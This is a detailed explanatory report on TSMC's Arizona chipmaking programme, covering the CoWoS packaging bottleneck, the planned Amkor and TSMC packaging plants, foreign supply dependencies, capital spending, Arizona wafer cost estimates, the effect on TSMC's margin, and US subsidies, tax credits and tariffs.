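A Blackwell processor combines two large logic chips with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers build each stack by thinning ordinary memory chips, piling up eight or more of them and running vertical wires through the pile. AI processors spend much of their time fetching data, so the stacks have to sit within millimetres of the logic chips, and each stack has about a thousand data lines. An ordinary circuit board can't carry wiring that fine.

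Packaging begins with testing the chips while they are still on the wafer. A machine presses fine probes onto each chip's contacts and records which chips work, so that expensive memory isn't wasted on defective ones. Other machines add solder bumps, which will carry power and signals, and cut the wafer into separate chips.

The good chips then go onto an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that links them to each other and to the memory. TSMC makes the interposers on separate 12-inch wafers and mounts the chips before cutting those wafers, hence the "chip on wafer" in the name CoWoS. Blackwell uses a version called CoWoS-L, whose interposer is mostly resin, with small pieces of silicon embedded where the wiring has to be finest.

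After cutting, each unit goes onto a substrate, a stiff plate of copper and insulating film several centimetres across. The substrate spreads the unit's tiny connections far enough apart for a circuit board. The packaging company adds a lid to carry away heat, then runs the finished processor at full speed in a final test.

Mistakes in joining are expensive because one bad connection can ruin a unit that already contains two good logic chips and eight good memory stacks. If each of those ten parts is attached correctly 99.5% of the time, about 95% of finished units will work, but at 98% only about 82% will. Customers therefore have good reason to be careful about moving a design to a less experienced packaging company.

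| Step | Where it happens today | Planned for Arizona? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the logic wafer | Phoenix, for some N4 designs | Already there |
| Testing, bumping and cutting the wafer | Mostly Taiwan | Yes |
| Making the memory stacks | Mostly South Korea | No |
| Joining chips and memory on an interposer | Taiwan | Yes |
| Making the substrate | Mostly Japan and Taiwan | No |
| Mounting on the substrate and final test | Mostly Taiwan | Yes |

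### CoWoS and fan-out packaging

Phone processors usually need simpler packaging. In fan-out packaging, the manufacturer sets a chip in resin and builds thin wiring directly on top of it, spreading beyond the chip's edges, with no separate interposer. Deutscher notes that fan-out costs less than an interposer, which has made it popular with phone makers. Apple has used TSMC's version, InFO, for iPhone processors since 2016.

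Fan-out suits a product with one main chip and modest memory traffic. CoWoS is for processors that combine several large chips with many memory stacks, as nearly all leading AI accelerators do. It places the logic chips and the memory side by side on the interposer, although Deutscher describes it as a way of stacking chips on top of one another. Only the memory chips within each HBM stack are piled up. TSMC stacks logic chips with a different technology, SoIC, which some processors use together with CoWoS.

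Both kinds of packaging matter for Phoenix, since Apple takes much of the first fab's output and Nvidia's processors come from the same building.

### Why CoWoS has limited the supply of AI chips

An accelerator designed for CoWoS packaging can't ship until it is packaged, even if its logic wafers are ready. TSMC built its CoWoS lines for a small market of specialised chips, and AI demand outgrew them in 2023. It has been adding capacity ever since. In October 2025 it was still working to narrow the gap for 2026 and put off giving a capacity figure until the following year, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Packaging was still limiting customers' growth in July 2026.

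TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but analysts estimate it was about 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 75,000 to 80,000 at the end of 2025. Forecasts made around the start of 2026 for the end of that year went as high as 130,000, which would be more than triple the capacity two years earlier.

The number of processors has grown more slowly than that because the packages are getting bigger. Engineers measure an interposer against the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 8.6 square centimetres. A Blackwell interposer is a little over three times that size. Wei told analysts in October 2026 that TSMC was producing packages of five times the limit and developing packages of nine and fourteen times, as 张 reported. Wei said he believed no other company could make the current size.

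| Interposer size, in reticle limits | Area | Square units that fit on a 12-inch wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (roughly Blackwell) | 28 cm² | About 16 |
| 5 | 43 cm² | About 12 |
| 9 | 77 cm² | About 5 |
| 14 | 120 cm² | About 3 |

The last column is calculated from geometry alone and ignores defects and the unusable edge of the wafer. It still helps explain why TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel and wastes less space at the edges. A larger package holds more computing power, so computing power per wafer doesn't fall in proportion to the number of units. But a customer who needs a given number of processors will take up more of the line with each generation.

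TSMC spends far less on packaging than on fabs. Advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items together account for only 10 to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or at most about $13 billion. TSMC has a commercial reason to let other companies share the packaging work. Wei said on its July call that when customers can get packaging elsewhere, TSMC sells more wafers, which are most of its business.

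He was answering a question about EMIB-T, an Intel technology that connects chips through small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a large interposer. Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, a day's drive from Phoenix, which makes EMIB-T the closest thing to an American alternative for Arizona wafers today. But engineers have to design a processor's connections for one packaging technology or the other, so Nvidia can't simply send Blackwell chips to New Mexico.

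### What the trip to Taiwan costs

Arizona wafers for AI processors almost certainly still go to Taiwan for packaging. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Blackwell chips made in Phoenix would have to be shipped back to Taiwan because Arizona had no CoWoS capacity. Two years later, neither TSMC nor Amkor, the American company that is to do some of TSMC's packaging, has opened a packaging plant in Arizona.

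Flying the wafers to Taiwan adds little to the total production time. A nonstop flight from Phoenix to Taipei takes about 13 hours, and packing, trucking and customs probably stretch the journey to a few days. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. If the finished processors return to the United States for assembly into servers, the two crossings might add about a week to a process of four months or more.

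Freight adds little to the cost of chips because they are so small and valuable. A standard shipping box holds 25 wafers, each with room for about 60 chips of Blackwell's size. If 45% of the chips work, as in the earlier yield example, one box holds enough working chips for more than 300 processors.

Amkor and TSMC said in a joint announcement in June (Amkor, 2026) that more packaging in the region would get products to customers faster, but they didn't estimate by how much. Most of any time saved would probably come from shorter queues. Wafers from Phoenix now wait for the same CoWoS lines as wafers from Taiwan, so the Arizona fabs can't relieve a packaging shortage, and an interruption in Taiwan would stop output from both places.

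### The plants that would close the gap

| Plant | State in December 2026 | Latest target |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, phase 1 | Under construction | Production in early 2028 |
| TSMC, first packaging plant | Early construction | Before 2029 |
| Amkor, phase 2 | Construction to begin in late 2027 | Complete by the end of 2029 |
| TSMC, second packaging plant | Planned | No date |

Amkor should be the first to package TSMC's Arizona chips in the state. It is the largest American company that packages and tests chips for others, and its Arizona campus is in Peoria, a short drive from TSMC's site. When it broke ground in October 2025, it expected to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC was already counting on an outside plant, and on its earnings call that month it mentioned a partner's plant that was under construction, according to Roadshowing's *台积电 (TSM.US)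 2025年第三季度业绩电话会*.

The partnership began in October 2024 with a memorandum of understanding, under which TSMC would buy "turnkey" packaging and testing from Amkor in Peoria, with InFO and CoWoS among the technologies under consideration (TSMC, 2024). In June 2026 the companies followed it with a ten-year framework agreement for TSMC to buy Amkor's services. They published no volumes, prices or starting date.

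They also did not announce a licence for CoWoS, so it is unclear how much of the process Amkor will run. In Taiwan, TSMC generally joins the chips to the interposer itself and leaves some of the later work on substrates to other companies. If it divides the work the same way in Arizona, Amkor's plant could not finish an AI processor until TSMC opened its own packaging plant or shipped in half-finished units. However, the word "turnkey" suggests a complete service. *TSMC and Amkor Sign 10-Year Deal to Boost US Chip Packaging* (2026), a news agency report, also suggests this by describing the June agreement as building on a memorandum for CoWoS.

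In September, Amkor (2026) announced that customers' commitments already exceeded the 33,000 square metres of cleanroom it had planned for phase 1, the first building. It decided to add 60,000 square metres and raised the planned investment from $7 billion to about $12 billion. The campus will be able to bump and probe wafers as well as assemble and test the finished products, so a wafer could go through every packaging step there. But the larger part of the cleanroom won't be ready until the end of 2029, and volume production will probably follow in 2030.

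TSMC will also have to share Amkor's space. Apple said in 2023 that it would be the Peoria plant's first and largest customer. Nvidia has a multi-year, $1.5 billion agreement with Amkor to develop packaging and test technology, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026).

TSMC can pay for its own first plant from the $20 billion transfer that Taiwan's government approved in July, but it has not published the plant's capacity.

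Whether all this will be enough depends on how many AI chips Phoenix makes. One wafer of Blackwell-sized logic chips yields roughly 14 to 25 processors, depending on how many partly faulty chips Nvidia can still use. An interposer wafer holds about 16 processors, so each logic wafer needs one or two wafers' worth of CoWoS.

If half of the roughly 30,000 wafers a month planned for the second Phoenix fab went to AI processors, those processors would need at least 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month, about a fifth of TSMC's worldwide CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. The fab is due to open in the third quarter of 2027, before either packaging company is ready. Phoenix will send a growing number of wafers to Taiwan for at least several months, and quite possibly for years.

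### What would still come from abroad

Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, said the June agreement would help give customers "a full U.S. supply chain", from silicon manufacturing to tested devices. That is a fair description of the manufacturing steps at TSMC and Amkor, but many of the inputs would still come from other countries.

Memory is the largest gap. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM in South Korea, and Micron, the American supplier, makes most of its HBM in Japan and Taiwan. SK Hynix plans to assemble stacks in Indiana from 2028, but with memory chips from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho and intends to package HBM in the United States, which could eventually supply part of the demand. SK Hynix's stacks for HBM4, the newest generation, also sit on a base chip that TSMC makes outside the United States.

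Wafers made in Arizona are now flown to Taiwan to be packaged with memory from nearby South Korea. Once the packaging plants in Arizona open, the memory will be flown to Arizona instead.

The substrates would have to make the same journey. Japanese and Taiwanese companies such as Ibiden and Unimicron make most of the large ones used in AI processors. Nearly all of these contain ABF, an insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. On TSMC's October 2026 call, an analyst listed HBM, ABF and advanced packaging among the possible limits on AI chip supply. A new plant in Arizona would ease only the packaging limit.

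The fabs also have foreign suppliers. Japanese companies dominate the market for photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that transfer a circuit pattern to the wafer. Japan also supplies many of the world's blank silicon wafers, although the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers now makes 12-inch wafers in Texas. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Their mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, but ASML builds their light sources in San Diego.

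The effect of a stoppage would depend on which of these supplies it interrupted. A fab that can't get new lithography machines can keep running the ones it has as long as ASML can service them, but a packaging plant that can't get memory or substrates has to stop once its stocks run out.

Some suppliers are moving closer. Gudeng, a Taiwanese maker of the carriers that protect wafers and packages in transit, opened a plant in Arizona on 6 October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC supplier Gudeng launches operations at Arizona plant* (2026). Makers of bulk chemicals and gases have also built plants there. These products are bulky or easy to make locally. But HBM, ABF and lithography machines come from a few companies with decades of experience, and TSMC's $265 billion does not pay to move any of them.

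## How TSMC pays for the plants and what Arizona production costs it

TSMC says it is building so much in Phoenix because its American customers want the capacity. EconoTimes reports that TSMC has named Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as companies that would get more American-made chips and packaging. These customers also largely pay for the plants, because TSMC can cover construction costs with what it earns on their orders.

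### Who wants chips from Arizona

| Customer | What it makes or plans to make in Phoenix |
|---|---|
| Apple | Chips for iPhones, iPads, Apple Watches and other products |
| Nvidia | Blackwell AI processors |
| AMD | Fifth-generation EPYC server processors, later the sixth generation on N2 and other products on A14 |
| Qualcomm | Two Snapdragon processors (planned) |
| Broadcom | No product disclosed |

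EconoTimes reports that Qualcomm's plan covers the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 and the Snapdragon Extreme Gen 6. If these chips use N3, the second fab could make them from late 2027. But Qualcomm tends to move its best phone chips to TSMC's newest node early. If it chooses N2, it will probably have to wait for the third fab, as AMD will. Broadcom, which helps Google and other companies design their own AI chips, has disclosed the least about its plans.

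In July, Wei told analysts that TSMC expands only because customers need it to, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電法說》魏哲家：亞利桑那再加碼千億美元支出 擴2奈米及更先進製程*. *TSMC Stacks its US Pledge to $265 Billion Amidst AI Chip Demand* (Zafar, 2026) quotes him as saying that cloud companies, which buy the chips TSMC's customers design, were sending a "very strong signal and positive outlook". But he said the pace of the new plants would depend on the market.

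He also said TSMC would be careful not to add capacity too quickly (方, 2026, *台積電美國廠加碼千億美元投資 總額達2650億美元*). One danger is that customers order more AI chips than data centres can install. 张 reported that by October TSMC was sending its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centres, and that Wei said the findings were good. These checks give TSMC some protection against inflated orders, but they can't show whether cloud companies will still want as many chips in the 2030s, when most of the new fabs would be running.

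TSMC can't currently meet all its orders, so customers will take advanced wafers from almost anywhere. Strong demand for its chips therefore doesn't prove strong demand for chips made in Arizona. Customers do have reasons to prefer Arizona, including American tariffs and the risk of depending on Taiwan. If they still pay extra for Arizona wafers once Taiwanese ones are easier to get, that will be better evidence of demand for Arizona production.

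Cost may also slow the programme. 三立新聞網 reported in July, without naming a source, that TSMC would expand production in Arizona only if the cost was acceptable and its staff there were skilled and experienced enough.

### How the money reaches Phoenix

TSMC's operations brought in about NT$920 billion (roughly $29 billion) in cash in the third quarter of 2026, according to the call transcript that 张 published. TSMC spent $13.8 billion on plant and equipment and paid about $5 billion in dividends. At the end of the quarter it held $126 billion in cash and securities, nearly half the $265 billion pledge, so a lack of money is unlikely to hold back the Phoenix plan. ABC News' *Taiwan computer chipmaker TSMC pledges another $100B to expand US chipmaking capacity* (2026) reported that TSMC raised its 2026 capital spending forecast by $8 billion in July. Even after that increase, its operations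 were bringing in far more than it spent.

In May 2026, TSMC's board approved a company-wide appropriation and a capital injection of up to $20 billion for TSMC Arizona. The two sums may overlap, because the subsidiary can use the cash to buy machines that the appropriation covers.

Once Taiwan's government has approved a capital injection and TSMC has transferred the money, the subsidiary can pay its builders and equipment suppliers. This spending reduces TSMC's profits gradually, through depreciation. Once a plant or machine is ready for use, TSMC charges part of its price to each year of its expected life.

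Most of the cost of a fab is in its machines. The $40.9 billion that the board appropriated in November 2026 shows the pattern for the whole company, as EconoTimes broke it down:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for advanced processes | $19.4 billion | 48% |
| Property and leased assets | $10.8 billion | 26% |
| Research and recurring equipment budgets for 2027 | $6.1 billion | 15% |
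| Advanced packaging, mature and specialty processes | $4.6 billion | 11% |

TSMC can build many shells without committing to the full pledge, because most of the machines can come later. Land costs even less, and 方 reports that TSMC paid nearly $200 million for land south of its original campus, less than a thousandth of the pledge. Groundbreakings are therefore weak evidence of how much TSMC will spend, and machine deliveries are much better evidence.

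### What TSMC has spent so far

TSMC doesn't publish a running total of its spending in Arizona. The most detailed record is the list of capital injections that Taiwan's government has approved, which appears in Newtalk's *台積電赴美投資核准達440億美元 經部：預期持續送件審查* (2026).

| Approved | Capital for TSMC Arizona |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | $3.5 billion |
| March 2023 | $3.5 billion |
| September 2023 | $4.5 billion |
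| June 2024 | $5.0 billion |
| September 2024 | $7.5 billion |
| July 2026 | $20.0 billion |
| **Total** | **$44.0 billion** |

The December 2020 sum includes about $30 million to set up the subsidiary. Newtalk counts that as a separate approval, so it reports seven approvals, while the ministry counted six in July.

The ministry told the Central News Agency that it reviews only the capital TSMC puts into its Arizona subsidiary, not everything the subsidiary spends. TSMC Arizona also raised about $9 billion from bonds in 2021 and 2022. Together with the capital injections approved up to 2024, this gave it about $33 billion, before any government grants or income from chips. It had probably spent or committed most of that by 2026, when TSMC asked to send it another $20 billion.

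If the subsidiary had also spent all the new money, the total would be $53 billion. A reasonable estimate for spending by December 2026 is therefore $30 billion to $55 billion, or 11 to 21% of the pledge. Spending could be a little higher because grants and chip sales also pay for construction, but it is very unlikely to be near half the pledge, since TSMC has only one fab in production and has barely started on several others.

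### How long $265 billion would take to spend

At $62 billion a year, the midpoint of the 2026 forecast, TSMC's entire worldwide capital expenditure would cover the $265 billion pledge in a little over four years. If only a third of that went to Arizona, or nearly $21 billion a year, the pledge would take about 13 years to spend. TSMC has probably already spent $30 billion to $55 billion of it, so the rest would take 10 to 11 years, until about 2037.

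The one-third share is an assumption. TSMC hasn't said how much of its capital spending goes to Arizona or set a timetable for the pledge. A higher overall budget would shorten the programme considerably. Analysts expect a higher budget in 2027, with forecasts averaging $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey and a forecast of $90 billion from the bank UBS, as 张 reports.

| Annual capital expenditure worldwide | One fifth to Arizona | One third to Arizona | One half to Arizona |
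|---|---|---|---|
| $62 billion | 21 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| $75 billion | 18 years | 11 years | 7 years |
| $90 billion | 15 years | 9 years | 6 years |

*Time needed to spend $265 billion from zero.*

The United States will probably receive less than a third of TSMC's capital spending over the next few years. By Wei's October count, only five or six of the plants TSMC will build in that time, about 30%, will be overseas, and some of those will be outside the United States. Plants cost more to build in America, which raises Arizona's share of the spending. But for the US to receive half, TSMC would have to shift much more of its planned construction away from Taiwan. The programme is therefore likely to last well into the 2030s unless total spending grows faster than analysts expect.

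### Why an Arizona wafer costs more

Most of the extra cost of constructing a fab in the United States rather than Taiwan comes from the building, because the machines inside cost about the same in both places. Huang said in January 2023 that buildings and facilities for an American fab could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan. He attributed the difference to wages, permits, safety rules, inflation and the cost of learning to build in a new place.

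As a simplified example, suppose a fab that processes 30,000 wafers a month needs $10 billion of machines whether it is in Taiwan or Arizona, but its building costs $2 billion in Taiwan and $8 billion in Arizona. The fab would then cost $12 billion in Taiwan and $18 billion in Arizona, or 50% more.

But a building lasts much longer than a machine is useful, so TSMC can spread its cost over more years. If it depreciates the machines over five years and the building over 20, the annual charges are:

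| | Taiwan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Building | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Depreciation per wafer | About $5,800 | About $6,700 |

The more expensive building adds about $830 to each wafer. If machines account for two thirds of a Taiwanese wafer's total cost, that wafer costs about $8,300. A fab that costs 50% more to build can therefore produce wafers that cost only 10% more. The gap would be somewhat larger in practice because some of the building's systems wear out in less than 20 years, but government grants and tax credits would reduce it.

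Higher American wages add little to the cost of a wafer, because machines do most of the work in a modern fab. If labour makes up 2% of a wafer's cost in Taiwan and American workers cost three times as much, the total rises by 4%. The difference in labour costs is larger while a fab is new, because it needs extra engineers to set up the equipment and employees from Taiwan to train the local staff.

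Materials also cost more in Arizona because TSMC's suppliers developed around its fabs in Taiwan. Wei said at National Taiwan University in January 2025 that shipping sulfuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucking it to Phoenix cost TSMC less than buying it in the United States. New chemical plants in Arizona should narrow this difference, but they will need enough orders from the fabs to run efficiently.

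TSMC's largest sites in Taiwan can process more than 100,000 wafers a month, and their buildings share engineers, spare parts and support systems. The first Phoenix fab was planned for about 20,000 wafers a month. Adding fabs to the site should therefore lower the cost of each wafer, and Huang said in October that TSMC would use Arizona's growing scale to lower its costs.

Leaving a fab empty or half-used adds far more to TSMC's costs than an expensive building does. If the Arizona fab in the example ran at half capacity, depreciation would rise from about $6,700 to $13,300 a wafer, because TSMC would spread the same annual charge over half as many wafers. TSMC therefore has a strong reason to wait for orders before it fills a building with machines.

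### Estimates from under 10% to about 50%

The lowest well-known estimate comes from Dan Hutcheson of the research company TechInsights, who calculated in March 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10% more than in Taiwan. He reasoned that equipment, which costs the same everywhere, makes up well over half of the cost of a wafer, while labour makes up very little.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. That range is for what a customer pays, which depends on TSMC's pricing as well as its costs.

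Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2020 that building and running a fab for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. They attributed 40 to 70% of the gap to other governments' more generous subsidies. The association was lobbying for American subsidies at the time, so it stood to benefit from a high estimate. The estimate also predates the CHIPS Act, so it is out of date for any company that receives support under the act.

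TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, gave the highest figure, saying in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more. He based this on TSMC's long experience with an older plant in Washington state. That plant was small and far from TSMC's main suppliers, and Chang was openly sceptical of American efforts to bring chipmaking back to the country.

| Estimate | Extra cost | What it describes |
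|---|---|---|
| Hutcheson, 2025 | Under 10% | Processing a wafer in Phoenix |
| Su, 2025 | 5 to 20% | What AMD pays for its chips |
| Boston Consulting Group and trade group, 2020 | About 30% | Building and running a fab for ten years, without the CHIPS Act |
| Chang, 2022 | About 50% | Experience at an older, smaller American plant |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. An extra cost of 10 to 20% is plausible for a Phoenix fab that runs full and receives American support, while 50% may be too low for one that has just opened.

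### What overseas fabs do to TSMC's margin

TSMC doesn't publish the cost of an Arizona wafer, but it estimates how much its overseas fabs reduce its company-wide gross margin. On the October 2026 call, Huang put the reduction at almost 2 percentage points for 2026, 张 reported. He expects it to grow to 3 or 4 points in the next few years as more American fabs begin production. In 2025 TSMC had expected a reduction of 2 to 3 points in the early years, so the effect so far is slightly smaller than expected.

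The future effect that EconoTimes gives as "3% to 4%" is in percentage points and is not in addition to the current reduction. TSMC had third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion and a gross margin of 66.4%, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026). If overseas fabs lowered that margin by 2 points, it would have been 68.4% without them.

| Effect of overseas fabs | Gross margin | Gross profit on $46.72 billion |
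|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | $32.0 billion |
| 2 points (about the 2026 level) | 66.4% | $31.0 billion |
| 3 points | 65.4% | $30.6 billion |
| 4 points | 64.4% | $30.1 billion |

On the same revenue, a gross margin reduction of 3 to 4 points would cost TSMC $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion a quarter. About $0.9 billion of that is already in its results, so gross profit would fall by another $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion. TSMC can easily afford this. Its gross margin fell by 1.3 points between the second and third quarters of 2026, mainly because it was starting up N2 production in Taiwan.

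The forecast also provides a check on the cost estimates. Direct costs took about a third of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter. If a wafer costs 10% more to make and sells for the same price, the margin on that wafer therefore falls by only about 3.4 points. The effect on the whole company depends on how much of its revenue comes from overseas fabs:

| Extra cost of an overseas wafer | 10% of revenue from overseas fabs | 20% of revenue | 30% of revenue |
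|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points | 3.4 points | 5.0 points |

A 10% extra cost can't produce a reduction of 3 to 4 points at any of these shares. TSMC must expect the extra cost of its average overseas wafer to be much higher than 10%, or expect the wafer to earn less for other reasons. Its forecast includes Japan and Germany, where some fabs make older, less profitable chips. But Huang specifically linked the increase to new American fabs, where TSMC has to pay for a full set of machines and staff before the fabs reach full output.

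Hutcheson's estimate could still be right for a mature fab. But TSMC plans to open one Phoenix fab after another, so part of the site will be in its expensive early stage for many years. The site's overall cost will probably stay well above his figure until construction slows.

### How much of the extra cost customers pay

TSMC passes on at least part of the difference to customers. Wei said in April 2024 that customers who wanted chips from a particular place would have to share the extra cost. In October 2026 he confirmed that wafer prices varied with the technology and where the wafers were made, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. TSMC hasn't published a percentage for Arizona, so Su's range of 5 to 20% remains the best public indication.

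A price increase in that range could cover a much larger percentage increase in cost, because TSMC's prices are about three times its direct costs. If a wafer sells for $25,000 and costs $8,400 to make, TSMC could cover a 50% increase in cost, or $4,200, by raising the price by 17%. It would earn the same profit in dollars, but its gross margin would fall because the price would be higher. To keep the margin unchanged, it would have to raise the price by the full 50%.

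AI companies can absorb such increases more easily than phone makers can. A 20% surcharge on a $25,000 wafer is $5,000. One wafer can supply 14 to 25 Blackwell processors, so the surcharge adds about $200 to $360 to a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A wafer of phone processors might provide 540 working chips, which would put the surcharge at only about $9 each. But that is a larger share of a phone chip's value, and a company that buys 100 million chips a year would pay about $900 million more.

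Customers could become less willing to pay higher prices if AI demand fell or if Samsung and Intel offered cheaper American capacity. For now, the shortage gives TSMC most of the bargaining power. Even so, its margin forecast implies that it doesn't expect higher prices to fully offset its overseas costs.

### Profit at the Arizona subsidiary

TSMC Arizona lost money every year from 2021 to 2024, including about NT$14.3 billion (roughly $450 million) in 2024, when it was paying for a fab that had hardly begun to sell chips. It made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC approves $20 billion injection for Arizona Fab 21 expansion* (2026).

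The profit fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million in the third. The journalist Tim Culpan reported that a power failure at the gas supplier Linde had stopped the fab in September and ruined some of its wafers. The cost of preparing the next fabs probably also contributed to the drop. Most of the year's profit came in the fourth quarter, after production had recovered.

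The Arizona subsidiary can be profitable and still lower TSMC's gross margin, because any fab with a margin below the company's exceptionally high average reduces that average. The subsidiary's profit is also an imperfect measure of what Arizona production earns, because most of TSMC's research takes place in Taiwan, American support lowers the subsidiary's costs, and its income depends partly on how the group divides revenue between its companies.

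A profit of $514 million is small for TSMC, which as a whole earned that much about every two days in the third quarter of 2026. It is about 2% of the $24 billion in capital that Taiwan had approved for the subsidiary by the end of 2024, though much of that money went into fabs that weren't yet producing chips. The profit shows that the first fab, with American support, can cover its running costs and depreciation once it has enough orders.

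TSMC will have to start depreciating the second fab's machines when they are ready for use, probably before the fab reaches full output. Unless the first fab's earnings grow enough to cover the resulting shortfall, the subsidiary could return to a loss in 2027 even if the second fab opens on time.

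## What the US government gives and asks in return

Making chips costs TSMC more in Arizona than in Taiwan, and the US government is trying to narrow the gap. It helps fund construction with a grant, loans and a tax credit. The tax credit is worth far more to TSMC than the better-known grant. The government has also threatened tariffs on chips from companies that don't build in the United States, but it has mostly not imposed them yet.

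### The CHIPS Act award

The CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to support chip factories. On 15 November 2024, the department announced TSMC Arizona's final award, which is worth up to $11.565 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The award is for the first three fabs and includes a grant of up to $6.6 billion and loans of up to $5 billion. The grant is the more valuable part, because TSMC would have to repay the loans and has so much cash that it has little need for them.

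The department pays the grant by reimbursing TSMC for part of its spending each time the company reaches a project milestone they agreed on. The third fab won't open until near the end of the decade, so TSMC probably won't receive the last of the money until then.

Huang said in January 2025 that TSMC had received the first $1.5 billion of its American grant by the end of 2024. The subsidy figures TSMC has published since then combine payments from several countries. Taiwan News reports that the United States, Japan, Germany and China together paid the company about $4.8 billion in 2024 and 2025. TSMC had therefore received between $1.5 billion and $4.8 billion of the American grant by the end of 2025, probably much less than the upper figure, because Japan and Germany were also subsidising new fabs.

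In return, TSMC agreed to share profits with the US government if the project earns much more than expected, and to forgo stock buybacks for five years, with some exceptions. Companies that take CHIPS Act money also can't substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

The Trump administration wanted better terms. In March 2025, Trump urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs were a better way to make companies build. In June, Lutnick told senators that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". TSMC already met that standard because it had pledged more investment while keeping its full grant. The grant was about 10% of the $65 billion plan and just under 4% of the $165 billion plan, and it is now 2.5% of the $265 billion plan. The percentage is a weak test of value for taxpayers, since a larger pledge costs a company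 nothing until it builds.

The government has also asked for shares. In August 2025 it converted Intel's grants into a 9.9% stake. The Arizona Technology Council's *TSMC's Arizona fab generates first profit* noted that Lutnick was then reportedly considering the same for TSMC and Micron, but the government has not announced a stake in either. According to Manufacturing Dive, the Commerce Department has since amended the awards of 14 companies, and some of the changes concern equity or profit-sharing. It is unclear whether TSMC is among the 14. The Congressional Research Service found no award that the government had publicly cut or withdrawn by July 2026.

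### The tax credit and its deadline

The investment tax credit refunds part of what a company spends on chip factories and their machines. Congress set it at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025, for plants and machines that enter service from 2026. The first fab opened too early for the higher rate, but the second should get it.

On $10 billion of eligible spending, the credit is worth:

| | At 25% | At 35% |
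|---|---|---|
| Eligible spending | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Tax credit | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Cost left to the company | $7.5 billion | $6.5 billion |

The company can't also deduct the refunded $3.5 billion from its taxable profits as depreciation. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, this raises its taxes by about $0.7 billion over later years, so the net benefit is about $2.8 billion. A company that owes less tax than the credit is worth can receive the difference in cash, which matters for TSMC Arizona because it lost money every year until 2025.

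The tax credit has no fixed ceiling, unlike the grant. At 35%, it is worth more than the $6.6 billion grant once TSMC has spent about $19 billion on eligible buildings and machines.

The credit can also offset most of the extra cost of construction. In the simplified example used earlier, a fab costs $18 billion in Arizona and $12 billion in Taiwan. If all the spending were eligible, the credit would reduce the Arizona cost to $11.7 billion. Taiwan's own tax credit, 5% on advanced machines, would reduce the cost there to about $11.5 billion. The two fabs would then cost nearly the same to build, but Arizona would still have higher running costs and the expense of starting up a new site.

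The credit is available only for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. To qualify, a company must have begun significant physical work, such as foundations, or paid at least 5% of the project's cost. A groundbreaking ceremony or site clearing isn't enough. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab 27 days before the deadline. The timing may be a coincidence, but the company had a strong financial reason not to wait until January.

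TSMC had begun six of its 12 planned facilities by the time of the ceremony. If the other six cost the average of about $22 billion each and all of that spending were eligible, TSMC would lose about $46 billion in credits by missing the deadline. The actual loss would be smaller, because some spending doesn't qualify and TSMC may already have done enough preparatory work for some of the later buildings to qualify. Even so, the deadline affects far more money than the grant does. Congress could extend it, and TSMC has a strong incentive to ask for an extension.

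### Tariffs on chips

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports on national security grounds after the Commerce Department investigates, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* explains. On 14 January 2026, Trump used it to impose a 25% duty on certain advanced computing chips and some products that contain them, effective the next day.

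The chip tariff covers very little of the trade. Morgan Lewis' *Section 232 Investigations Prompt Trade Negotiation* (2026) describes the taxed goods as a narrow group that the proclamation defines by technical specifications. Even these chips are exempt if the import helps build the American technology supply chain, according to EY (2026). The most important exemption is for chips and servers that go into American data centres. Importers can't reclaim the duty by re-exporting the goods, so the tariff affects chips that only pass through the United States, such as Nvidia processors on their way to China.

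| Chips from Taiwan | Section 232 duty in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips for American data centres | None |
| Advanced AI chips without an exempt use | 25% |
| Most other chips | None |

Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, a customs category that includes servers, in the first half of 2026, and that importers paid the duty on very few of them. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to almost $36 billion. American companies building AI data centres would have paid much of that, which is probably one reason the administration has been slow to remove the exemption.

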